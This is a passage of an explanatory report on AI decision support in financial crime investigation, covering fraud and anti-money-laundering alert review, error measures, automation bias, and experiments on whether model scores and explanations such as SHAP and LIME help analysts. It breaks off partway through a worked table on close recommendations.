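# Human oversight of AI decision support in financial crime investigation: training, automation bias and the limits of augmentation

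## What do financial crime investigators decide, and where does AI enter their work?

Financial crime investigators at banks, payment firms and online merchants decide what to do about transactions that may be criminal. They look mostly for fraud and money laundering. Fraud is deception for gain, such as paying with a stolen card. Money laundering is hiding where criminal money came from, typically by moving it through accounts until it passes for ordinary income. Staff can't review every payment, so software picks out unusual ones and raises an alert, a notice that a transaction or customer may need investigation. This software long relied on fixed rules, and in money-laundering work it mostly still does. Firms have since added machine-learning models that score payments and alerts and, more recently, language models that write up findings or carry out parts of an investigation.

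Firms usually describe this as decision support, meaning that the software provides information and a person decides. How meaningful that description is depends on what remains for the person to decide and on whether anyone later finds out if the decision was wrong. Both differ a good deal between fraud and money laundering.

### A payment fraud alert

Suppose someone orders a $900 phone from an online shop. Before the shop confirms the order, a model compares it with past orders and produces a score. The system accepts the payment if the score is below one threshold and refuses it if the score is above another. Scores in between form the review band, where an analyst decides. The analyst opens the order and sees that the card is new to the account, the parcel is going to an address the customer has never used, and the same device placed two other orders that morning. She can approve the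 order, refuse it, phone the customer, or escalate the alert to a more senior or specialised colleague. She has only minutes to decide because the customer is waiting. If the payment is an instant bank transfer, the money is hard to recover once it has been sent.

If the analyst approves an order and a thief was using the card, the real cardholder complains, the card issuer reverses the payment, and the shop receives a chargeback, often weeks later. Chargebacks are the closest thing this field has to a record of the right answers, but they are imperfect because some customers dispute purchases they did make and some victims never check their statements. A bigger problem is that an order the analyst refused cannot produce a chargeback. If the buyer was honest, he probably shops somewhere else, and nobody records the mistake. A fraud team therefore learns much more about the thieves it let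 through than about the customers it turned away.

### A money-laundering alert

Suppose a customer pays $9,500 in cash into an account several days in a row. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a rule flags the pattern because people sometimes split deposits to stay under that line. The pattern alone does not oblige the bank to do anything further. Under regulators' guidance of October 2025, summarised in NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), the bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer means to evade the cash-reporting rule. Someone therefore has to decide whether there are grounds for that suspicion.

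*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) uses observation and 23 interviews to trace how such an alert is handled at one unnamed European bank. The bank runs every transaction through 70 to 100 if-then rules, and any transaction that triggers a rule becomes an alert. Coordinators give each investigator a list of alerts and a deadline. The investigator either closes an alert with a written reason or sends it to case investigation, where a more advanced team may combine several alerts into one case. That team then closes the case or reports it.

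The American process is similar. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice from the Treasury bureau that receives SARs, divides the work into six stages: running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts, turning the real ones into cases, reviewing the cases, documenting decisions not to report, and filing. A designated person or committee makes the final decision, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners use. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious rather than from when the software raises an alert. That leaves investigators time to read widely. *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making* (Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, 2024) describes how they have to piece together information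 from sources such as sanctions lists, regulatory reports, social media and other web content, while the AI mostly analyses the transactions.

Bank investigators decide whether to file a suspicious activity report, which the FFIEC manual calls "an inherently subjective judgment". They do not have to confirm that a crime took place, which is a job for law enforcement. Whether to keep the customer is a separate decision. Each bank makes it by its own standards, but examiners expect banks to have criteria for closing accounts after repeated reports.

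After a bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), "the bank hears nothing more", according to the American Bankers Association (ABA). *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, covered 19 of its member banks. Those that kept track reported that a median of 4% of their SARs drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement in 2017. The other reports may still have been useful, because agents can search the database without contacting the bank. The ABA Banking Journal reported that more than 87% of the cases that IRS criminal investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing, though that count includes routine cash reports as well as SARs. The first figure is a share of reports and the second is a share of cases, and neither shows whether a particular SAR was good. The IRS announced a feedback partnership in March 2025, but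 banks have mostly received feedback on their writing. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* criticizes the evaluation of SARs for relying on clear writing and correctly ticked boxes, which can be assessed before an investigator has used the report.

A fraud model can learn from chargebacks, but a money-laundering model can usually learn only from what earlier investigators chose to report, so it learns to imitate them, mistakes included. Gerlings and Constantiou point out that this is defensible because international standards call for banks to report suspicion, not to predict convictions. But it means that when a reviewer and a model disagree about a laundering alert, there is often no independent fact to show which was right.

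### Four kinds of AI support

The obvious reason to use software is volume. US firms filed 2.75 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2019 and, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's summary *Where Dirty Money Stops*, 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. Much of the work is clerical. FinCEN estimated that reviewing an average new case takes 20 minutes and writing up a decision not to report takes 25. Its estimate for everything from case review onwards was 1.98 hours per SAR, which it kept in its *Supporting Statement* for the 2024 renewal of the form. One organisation surveyed 15 of its member banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets, and reported 21.41 hours. FinCEN replied that such large banks are not typical and that the survey did not break the hours down. The gap is presumably due in part to scope, since FinCEN left out research time that several commenters wanted counted.

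AI support for this work comes in four kinds, from the one that does least to the one that does most.

A **risk score** is a number, or a label such as high, medium or low, attached to a payment or an alert. The investigator still finds and reads all the evidence.

A **score with an explanation** also gives some reason for the number. This is usually a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method runs after the score is computed and lists the inputs that contributed most to it, such as a new device, an unusual hour, or an amount eight times the customer's average. The list directs attention to those facts and away from others.

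For a **drafted case file or SAR narrative**, a language model assembles the records and writes the summary. The investigator then starts from that summary rather than the records. Checking it properly means going back to the records, which uses up some of the time the draft saved.

An **agent** is a language model that chooses its own steps, querying one database and then another, and makes a recommendation or, if the firm allows it, a decision.

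There is little published evidence on how language-model tools perform in live work. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigation. None reported the time or dollar cost per decision, and none tested calibration, meaning whether cases given an 80% probability of fraud turn out fraudulent about 80% of the time. Only three had any evidence involving human judgement or users. Gabani coded the sources alone, without a cross-check, and acknowledges that the survey has little on fraud at traditional banks. Another concern is that easier drafting will lead to more suspicious activity reports (SARs) without necessarily improving them. One interviewee told Thomson Reuters in April 2026 that AI agents will guarantee this outcome, a forecast that fits the incentives.

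AI augments a decision when it informs a person who still makes it, and automates the decision when the system makes it. The European bank shows that this distinction depends on how a model is used, rather than on whether it is an agent. The bank used a single random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) to give alerts from its simpler rules a score from 1 to 100, and tried it in two arrangements. In the first, which was automation, the system closed the lowest-scoring alerts without showing them to investigators. This auto-closure cut investigators' workload by about 20%, and a dedicated team checked the closures. In the second, which was augmentation, investigators saw the score on screen and decided every alert. Gerlings and Constantiou observed that developers were responsible for the auto-closed alerts, while investigators were responsible for the ones they closed with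 the score in view.

So whether a tool decides or only advises does not depend on how sophisticated it is. As a workable test, a tool only advises if a person with the power to choose otherwise looks at the case before the outcome takes effect. By that test, most online payments are already decided automatically, because only those in the review band go to a person. Some arrangements are harder to classify. Coordinators at the European bank used the scores to decide which alerts went first. This did not close any alerts, but when there is a deadline, an alert's place in the queue may affect how much attention it gets. An agent whose recommendation an investigator approves with one click also barely counts as advising.

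### Error measures and the false-alert estimates

Four measures help describe how well an AI system flags financial crime. The base rate is the share of cases under review that are criminal or reportable. Recall is the share of those cases that the system catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are criminal or reportable.

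Suppose 1,000 out of a million card payments are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. A model catches 900 of them, so its recall is 90%, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments, which comes to 9,990. Analysts receive 10,890 alerts, of which 900 are real, so precision is about 8%. More than nine in ten alerts are false, a share that depends heavily on how rare the crime is. People in the industry often call this share the "false positive rate", but that term means the share of legitimate payments that are wrongly flagged, which here is 1%.

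For money-laundering alerts, estimates of that share are usually above 90%. Gerlings and Constantiou give 95–98% in one place and "over 90%" in another, both times citing a 2020 review article by Han and colleagues, so neither figure is a count from the bank they studied. The Bank Policy Institute provides a rough count. Its 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, equal to 4% of the alerts, so the other 96% apparently led to no SAR.

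The ratio is less reliable than it looks. FinCEN noted that the survey counted only money laundering alerts but included fraud SARs, which makes the yield look higher than it was. Several alerts can also lead to a single SAR, which makes the yield look lower. The banks reported their own figures to a lobby group that argues the reporting regime is inefficient. An alert counted as "false" if nobody filed a report, so the false alerts include any that investigators wrongly closed on real launderers.

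The 4% figure also doesn't measure recall, because nobody counts the laundering that triggered no rule. A bank could improve its ratio by raising its thresholds and missing more crime, which is why the FFIEC tells examiners that banks should not set alert volumes solely to suit their existing staff.

Taken at face value, the ratio means that a reviewer who closed every alert unread would match the official record 96% of the time, so accuracy alone is a nearly worthless measure of first-line review. Banks in the same survey filed SARs on an average of 42% of the alerts that had become cases, so case investigators' decisions are more evenly split between filing and not filing.

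### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves and to look less for contrary evidence. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, an analyst refuses an order because its fraud score is high, despite signs on the screen that the buyer is genuine. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a drafted case file leaves out a transfer to a relative's company, and the investigator never opens the full account history that would show it. When the monitoring rules miss a crime and the investigator receives no alert, the failure is one of detection, and the investigator could not have caught it by reviewing more carefully.

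Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, often after seeing it make a mistake. Investigators see mistakes all day when nine in ten of their alerts are false, so some may well develop this aversion.

Either tendency can let a criminal through or punish an innocent customer. Which one happens depends on what the advice was.

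| AI's advice | The truth | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Criminal | Crime caught | Crime missed (under-reliance) |
| Suspicious | Innocent | Customer wrongly refused or reported (over-reliance) | Customer left alone |
| Not suspicious | Criminal | Crime missed (over-reliance) | Crime caught |
| Not suspicious | Innocent | Customer left alone | Customer wrongly refused or reported (under-reliance) |

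A missed fraud costs a victim money, and missed laundering can bring the bank a heavy fine. The harm to innocent customers is easier to overlook. Shoppers know when a payment fails, but the subject of a suspicious activity report (SAR) isn't told, because US law forbids the bank to tell anyone involved about the report. The same law shields the bank from civil suits over it. If the reports repeat, the bank may close the account, and the customer can't dispute a suspicion he doesn't know about. An investigator who files a SAR because of a wrongly high score will probably never learn of the mistake from the customer or the police.

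## Do model scores and explanations help fraud analysts decide better?

Two experiments tested whether model scores and explanations help fraud analysts decide better, using the same three professional analysts, real orders from one large online merchant and the random forest model that scores them. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found that seeing the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) found that it made them faster and more accurate, though the merchant would have lost about as much money as without it. Neither experiment found that adding an explanation to the score significantly improved decisions. Several researchers on both papers worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, so the poor results for explanations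 at least ran against their employer's interest.

### How LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter explain a score

Both experiments used post-hoc explanations from three methods. For each payment, each method gives the model's inputs a number, which is positive if the input raised the fraud score and negative if it lowered the score. The analysts saw the six inputs with the largest numbers, described in ordinary language and shown in red if they raised the score or green if they lowered it.

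LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains the model's output for a single payment. It makes thousands of randomly altered copies of the payment, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same payment can produce different explanations, and *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) mentions this instability as a known concern. Jesus and colleagues used 5,000 copies per payment and fixed the random seed.

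SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a model's score among its inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the average payment scores 200. Given only that the device is new, the model would score this payment 400. Given only that the amount is unusual, it would score it 300. With both facts, the score is 600. Adding the device first credits it with 200 points and the amount with 200. Adding the amount first credits it with 100 and the device with 300. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the device gets 250 and the amount 150, which add up to the 400 points above average. A model with 111 inputs, like the merchant's, has far too many orders to try. Both experiments therefore used TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees to compute the exact answer in a practical amount of time.

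TreeInterpreter follows the payment's path through each tree in the forest. A tree sorts payments by a series of tests, and each branch has a known share of fraud among the past payments that reached it. If that share is 10% before the test for a new device and 30% among payments from new devices, TreeInterpreter attributes 20 percentage points to the new device. It adds up each feature's contributions along the path and averages them over all the trees.

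The three methods often give different reasons for the same score. Jesus and colleagues reported that SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% of their six listed inputs in common, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%. LIME also put one particular input on almost 90% of its lists, so that input can't do much to distinguish fraudulent purchases from legitimate ones. When two inputs are correlated, there is no obvious way to decide how much each contributed to the score, and *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that this can distort SHAP's numbers.

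These methods describe how the model behaved, but they don't check whether the score is right. A new device and a large amount will head the list of factors whether the buyer is a thief or someone who has just replaced a laptop.

### The 2021 experiment: faster and less accurate

Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 orders from the merchant's review band in November 2019 so that half were fraudulent. The analysts could accept or decline each order. They reviewed 200 orders with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 with each kind of explanation added. Most orders went to a single analyst, but all three reviewed about one order in eight so that the researchers could measure agreement.

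| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score in view, the analysts got about half of these orders right, as a coin toss would. They missed three frauds in four and also declined slightly more honest orders than before, so they had become worse at telling the two groups apart, not just more lenient. The paper suggests that this happened because every order in the review band has a middling score, which mostly indicates that the model is unsure.

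The drop from 62% to 51% is less certain than the gain in speed. Its p-value is 0.08, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. That is within the one-in-ten limit set by the study's 90% confidence standard, but above the usual limit of one in twenty. The gain in speed has a p-value below 0.01.

Explanations appear to recover much of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues report in their abstract that all three explanation methods improved on the score alone, but they state in the body of the paper that the improvement was not statistically significant. They had sized this stage to detect differences of about 15 points, and the gains were between 5 and 9, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of that size. Analysts were still less accurate with each of the three methods than with the data alone, though those differences weren't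 significant either.

Agreement between analysts also varied. Pairs of analysts gave the same answer on 77% of the shared orders with data only and on 63% with the score. Agreement then rose to 85% with LIME but only to 64% with SHAP. The paper attributes part of the fall to how few orders the analysts shared.

### The 2022 experiment: faster, more accurate and no cheaper

Amarasinghe and colleagues objected that the 2021 experiment did not resemble the job. Half the orders in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of reviewed orders in the merchant's real queue. On the job, analysts can also escalate an order. The experiment measured accuracy, which gives a $10 order the same weight as a $1,000 order. Their own experiment used the same model and the same three analysts, with orders the analysts had not seen. They also published a shorter version for the AAAI conference in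 2024.

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50%, by selection | 15%, as in the live queue |
| Choices | Accept or decline | Accept, decline or escalate |
| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 for each explanation method | 500 |
| Main measure of a good decision | Accuracy, recall, false positive rate | Percent dollar regret |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random and irrelevant reasons |
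| Questions about confidence | None | After decisions in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

Percent dollar regret is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions throw away. The authors estimated its parts from the merchant's records and from talking to the analysts. An accepted honest order is worth four times its price, once for the sale and three times more for what the customer is likely to spend later. A missed fraud costs three times the order's price, because the merchant loses the goods, returns the money, pays fees and may attract more thieves. Blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times the price. That figure combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the later purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). So:

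percent dollar regret = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked honest orders) ÷ (4 × value of all honest orders)

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 orders of $100 each, of which 17 are honest and 3 fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth 17 × $400, or $6,800. She misses one fraud, which costs $300, and blocks one good customer, which costs $80. These errors give her a regret of $380, or 5.6% of the $6,800, and her accuracy is 90%. Now suppose the fraudulent order she missed was for a $900 phone. Her accuracy is still 90%, but her regret rises to $2,780, or about 41%. A few expensive orders can dominate the measure, which is realistic for a merchant but makes the results noisy.

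| What the analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Escalated | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
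| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random reasons | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant reasons | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score raised the analysts' accuracy by more than five points (p = 0.03) because they declined fewer honest orders, roughly 28 fewer in a batch of 500. They caught no more fraud, with recall staying near 49%. Blocking an honest order costs the merchant much less than missing a fraud, so regret barely moved and did not differ significantly under any of the cost assumptions tested. Declining fewer honest orders is a clear improvement for buyers, but a merchant that expects refused customers to come back will value it less than buyers do.

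Accuracy is misleading here for the same reason as with money-laundering alerts. Someone who approved every order without reading it would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition. The regret measure correctly ranks the analysts higher: if all orders had the same value, that person would lose about 13% of possible revenue, compared with about 9% for the analysts.

Most of the reported saving of 28 seconds per order comes from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, a figure they estimated from conversation and did not measure, and assumed that the senior colleague always got the answer right. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. The analysts' own reading time fell by only about six. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the analysts being right not to escalate those orders,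 and the steady recall figure suggests they mostly were.

Explanations slowed analysts down. Compared with the score alone, TreeSHAP added 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter 14, both statistically significant. Regret, accuracy, recall and escalation showed no significant change, but recall dropped by about ten percentage points with every explanation method. Each condition contained only around 75 frauds, so that drop represents seven or eight frauds, and an experiment this size could easily fail to confirm a real decline. The data give no sign that explanations helped analysts catch fraud, and they don't rule out that explanations made analysts miss more of it.

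The two placebo conditions tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. One listed randomly chosen model inputs. The other listed true but useless facts, such as the last digits of the card number or whether the shipping address contained "ave". Regret and accuracy were about the same as with real explanations, but analysts rated the information in both placebo conditions as much poorer than in any other condition, including those that gave no explanation.

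Real explanations raised confidence. Analysts said they were sure of their decision on 12% of orders with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest regret of the seven conditions, although that difference could well be due to chance.

In the interviews, one analyst said the explanations helped identify parts of the record to examine more closely. Another stopped reading them when they didn't make sense and got faster as a result. The third double-checked each one. Double-checking is slow but sensible, and analysts who look for links between non-financial crimes often do it with AI suggestions, according to *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026). The fraud analysts wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on past orders and whether its reasons matched the ones their team normally used,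 but none of the three methods provides either.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of Jesus and colleagues (2021) and attribute the difference to a more realistic design. This overstates the contrast on explanations. Their conference paper says Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two experiments do conflict on the score, which was associated with an 11-point loss of accuracy in one and a gain of nearly six points in the other.

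The score raised accuracy in the 2022 experiment and lowered it in the 2021 one, and the different shares of fraud can't explain this by arithmetic alone. Recall is calculated only on frauds and the false positive rate only on honest orders, so one can calculate the accuracy that each experiment's rates would give at the other's share of fraud. At the 2021 share of one half, the 2022 rates give about 65% accuracy with data only and 69% with the score, still a gain. At the 2022 share of 15%, the 2021 rates give about 77% and 72%, still a loss.

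Analysts' behaviour may also have differed. Analysts used to seeing one fraud in seven orders will probably approve too many when half are fraudulent, and in 2021 they called 77% of the shared orders legitimate. Amarasinghe and colleagues offer this as one reason for the poor performance. But the analysts had the same habits in every condition of the 2021 experiment, including the one with data only, so their habits explain the low accuracy throughout better than the drop in accuracy when they were shown the score.

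The remaining explanations for the difference between the two results are chance and experience. Chance is possible because the 2021 fall in recall, from 36% to 25%, came to about eleven frauds out of a hundred. Experience is possible because by 2022 the analysts had already worked through one experiment with the same model and may have learned how far to trust a middling score, though nobody tested this. The 2022 result deserves more weight because the experiment used more orders and conditions closer to the real job. Still, the same three analysts and the same model produced a statistically significant loss and then a statistically significant gain, which is reason to be cautious about quoting either figure as the effect of showing scores.

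### What three analysts in one queue can't settle

The study included all three analysts available for this queue, so the small number was hard to avoid. In 2022 all three showed the same general pattern, although one was much quicker than the others. Adjusting statistically for who made each decision left the effects on time almost unchanged. That adjustment accounts for differences among these three people, but neither it nor data from more orders can show how a fourth analyst would behave.

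Running the conditions in sequence is a harder problem because it affects each finding differently. The analysts always saw data first, then scores, then explanations, so some of the speed gain with scores may have come from practice. Practice should also have made them faster with explanations, so it is unlikely to account for the slowdown there, although unfamiliar text takes time to read at first. In 2022, analysts saw TreeSHAP before the other explanations and were slower with it than with the other real ones. The placebo conditions came last, and the authors think the analysts had by then learned to ignore unhelpful reasons. Elapsed time by itself doesn't explain the rise in confidence, because confidence fell in those last conditions to about its level with the score alone.

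The analysts also received no feedback during the experiments. In their normal job they periodically hear how they are doing and which orders they got wrong, and in the interviews they called this an important difference. An analyst who found out each week where following the score had led to a mistake might learn to use it, or its explanation, much better than these experiments suggest. The researchers proposed a trial with training and a performance review before the measurements begin.

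Both experiments covered only the review band, which at this merchant runs from 500 to 617 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. This is where human review is supposed to be worth its cost, but it is also where the score is least informative and the reasons for it are likely to be mixed. An explanation for a score of 950 might be much clearer, but a person at this merchant would rarely see it. Investigators at the European bank described earlier saw scores from 1 to 100 while deciding money-laundering alerts, and we can't infer from these experiments how very high or very low scores affected them.

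The lower accuracy in 2021 is not evidence of automation bias, because neither paper reports how often analysts followed the score when it was wrong. It is also hard to say what following the score would mean in the review band, where the model makes no clear recommendation.

### A check with simulated analysts

Perhaps the explanations contained useful information that the three analysts failed to use. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) investigated this by replacing the analysts with machine-learning models. Each model received what the analysts had received in one of the 2022 conditions (the order, the score and, where there was one, the explanation). It learned from 1,000 orders with known outcomes and then judged 500 others.

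Regret was 9.7% for the stand-in without an explanation, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME. The uncertainty ranges all overlap, and Martin and colleagues conclude that, as in the experiment with people, no method beat having no explanation. The support for this is limited, because the range for the stand-in without an explanation (4.7% to 12.7%) was wide enough to hide a moderate benefit, and the stand-ins predicted analysts' decisions on particular orders no better than the original fraud score did.

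These explanations are also unlikely to help much because they contain no new facts about the buyer. A method such as SHAP computes its list of factors from the model and the order, which the analyst can already see. The list can direct her attention and convey some of what the model learned from past fraud, but it can't give her information that the model lacks.

One comparison in the same paper weakly suggests that analysts working with the model did better than the model alone would have in this queue. On the orders that analysts reviewed with the score in view, their regret was 9.2%, while the model alone would have had a regret of 13.3%. The analysts' regret was also lower in the three explanation conditions. But the ranges overlap in every condition, and analysts could escalate hard orders, which the calculation counted as correct.

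Martin and colleagues also tried hiding the order and giving the stand-ins only the score and the six listed inputs. With TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, the stand-ins did almost as well, so the researchers suggest that a shorter screen might save analysts time. This is risky if the analyst's purpose is to catch the model's mistakes, because someone who sees only the facts that produced a score has very little information for spotting that the score is wrong. The analysts also gave a reason for caution when they said that nearly all the details matter somewhat in confirming that an order is honest.

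### More confidence without better decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a larger study than the 2022 experiment, found a similar result. Its 37 participants, some of them professional analysts, made 3,735 decisions or ratings with AI support across five datasets in a realistic fraud-detection system. Explanations based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, did not improve the analysts' performance but consistently raised their confidence. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to three people at one merchant. The paper warns that common ways of evaluating explanations may favour ones that encourage automation bias.

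That warning matters because much of the field evaluates explanations without examining the decisions people make with them. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) cites a review finding that more than 80% of explainable fraud detection studies use the model's predictive performance as a proxy for explanation quality. Other studies ask users for their opinion. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five audit and compliance professionals gave SHAP explanations for 20 flagged transactions a rating of 4.3 out of 5. The analysts in the 2022 experiment also liked their explanations. Written rationales from language models may carry the same danger, since *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that a coherent rationale was a source of misplaced confidence.

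*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigated how people think when they use AI advice, in an experiment outside fraud. In the study, 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They made a first guess and could change it after seeing an AI's answer, and about half also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers had altered the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once in the 12 tasks, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

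Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with these attitudes switched to its wrong answers more often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage misplaced trust. Perceived transparency also had a direct effect that reduced switches to wrong answers, partly offsetting the increase.

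This causal chain is plausible, but the experiment establishes only the first step. The researchers assigned explanations at random but measured trust with a questionnaire after the tasks, when people who had followed the AI had some reason to call it competent. Seeing explanations had a correlation of about 0.10 with making bad switches, and trust had about the same. With 200 people, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The participants were also paid volunteers guessing car prices, without the skills and responsibilities of fraud analysts, and they used a model that was right half the time, which an employer would be unlikely to keep.

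Explanations can help in other kinds of work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspecting pictures of electronic products found defects more reliably when the AI marked where it had found a problem, and they still took about 4.5 seconds per picture. An inspector can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a scratch. If the AI's explanation cites a new device, a fraud analyst can confirm that the device is new, but that doesn't tell her who is using it.

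## Does automation bias occur in compliance and fraud review teams?

Automation bias probably does occur in these teams, but nobody seems to have measured how often. The evidence comes from interviews, surveys and a few documented failures, and is mostly investigators' accounts of their own work. Measuring the bias would require an experiment in which investigators decide similar alerts with and without the AI's advice, some of the advice is wrong, and the researchers know the right answers. The experiments with fraud analysts came fairly close to this design but did not count how often analysts followed a wrong score. No experiments with anti-money-laundering teams have come that close, because banks rarely give researchers access and seldom learn which alerts were criminal.

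The measures firms usually use to evaluate their tools can't reveal automation bias. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts receive criminal money and pass it on. Three full-time analysts used it for a month, with a language model writing a narrative to explain each alert. The system raised 302 alerts a month with a yield rate of 89%, compared with 211 alerts and 61% for the rule-based reports already in use. If yield means the share of alerts that the analysts confirmed, it would rise if the alerts got better, but also if persuasive narratives made the analysts quicker to agree. The analysts said the narratives reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts and pointed out warning signs they didn't normally monitor. The reduced effort may be a real benefit, but analysts who had stopped checking the alerts would also report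 it.

### What investigators say about scores and procedures

Gerlings and Constantiou conducted 23 interviews at the European bank between August 2020 and August 2021. They interviewed developers, model validators and risk managers as well as investigators, so only some of the interviews are first-hand accounts of deciding on alerts. Investigators could defer to the bank's model when it labelled alerts high, medium or low risk and left the decision to them, but not when it closed alerts by itself, because they never saw those alerts.

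One investigator had never looked at the numerical scores but said of the labels, "This influences me quite a bit", and saw a high label as a reason to take the alert seriously. Another thought the score might help some colleagues decide but might also create a "mental bias". Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that showing the score risks biasing investigations, because investigators may put more effort into an alert the higher its score. They did not time the investigators or compare decisions made with and without the score, so this is a reasonable hypothesis based on a few people's descriptions of themselves.

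An investigator who spends longer on high-risk alerts is using the model as the bank intended. The score's influence becomes automation bias when the investigator gives the score more weight than its accuracy justifies. Staff at this bank had little basis for judging that accuracy. One coordinator did not know what the scores meant and couldn't recall any documentation about them. Coordinators received counts of the alerts the model had closed but no figures on how often it was right. A developer doubted that such figures would mean much to investigators.

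A much larger survey suggests that people in this field defer heavily to their employer's procedures. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, posted five one-question polls in 23 LinkedIn groups for money-laundering specialists. They counted 1,497 participants from 109 countries, almost half from commercial banks, with 250 to 576 answers per poll. Asked what most influenced the quality of their risk decisions, 54% chose organisational policy, 36% legislation and 8% personal factors. In another poll, on what best showed that a risk judgment was accurate, people with up to ten years' experience most often chose compliance with regulation, while more experienced people most often chose compliance with internal policy, so experience apparently did not make them more independent of their employer's rules.

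The researchers then interviewed nine of the participants, who averaged 13.4 years' experience. Seven of the nine stressed that their banks impose strict procedures on every employee. One said that customer checks were satisfactory "when you have ticked all the boxes". Ogbeide and colleagues conclude that experts often rely heavily on their organisation's framework, partly because they fear repercussions, and sometimes at the expense of independent judgment.

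This study polled experts who chose to respond, and it did not test AI. Those who said policy improves decisions may simply work for banks with good policies. The findings are still relevant to automation bias because banks can write a model's score into their procedures. An investigator who rejected the score would then also depart from procedure, which these experts seem reluctant to do.

### Why a wrong recommendation to close is easy to accept

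Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 500 should be reported to the authorities. A model with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate sorts them into alerts to investigate and alerts to close.

| Model's recommendation | Deserve a report | Do not | Total | Recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 400 | 950 | 1,350 | 29.6% |
| Close | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 | 98.8% |

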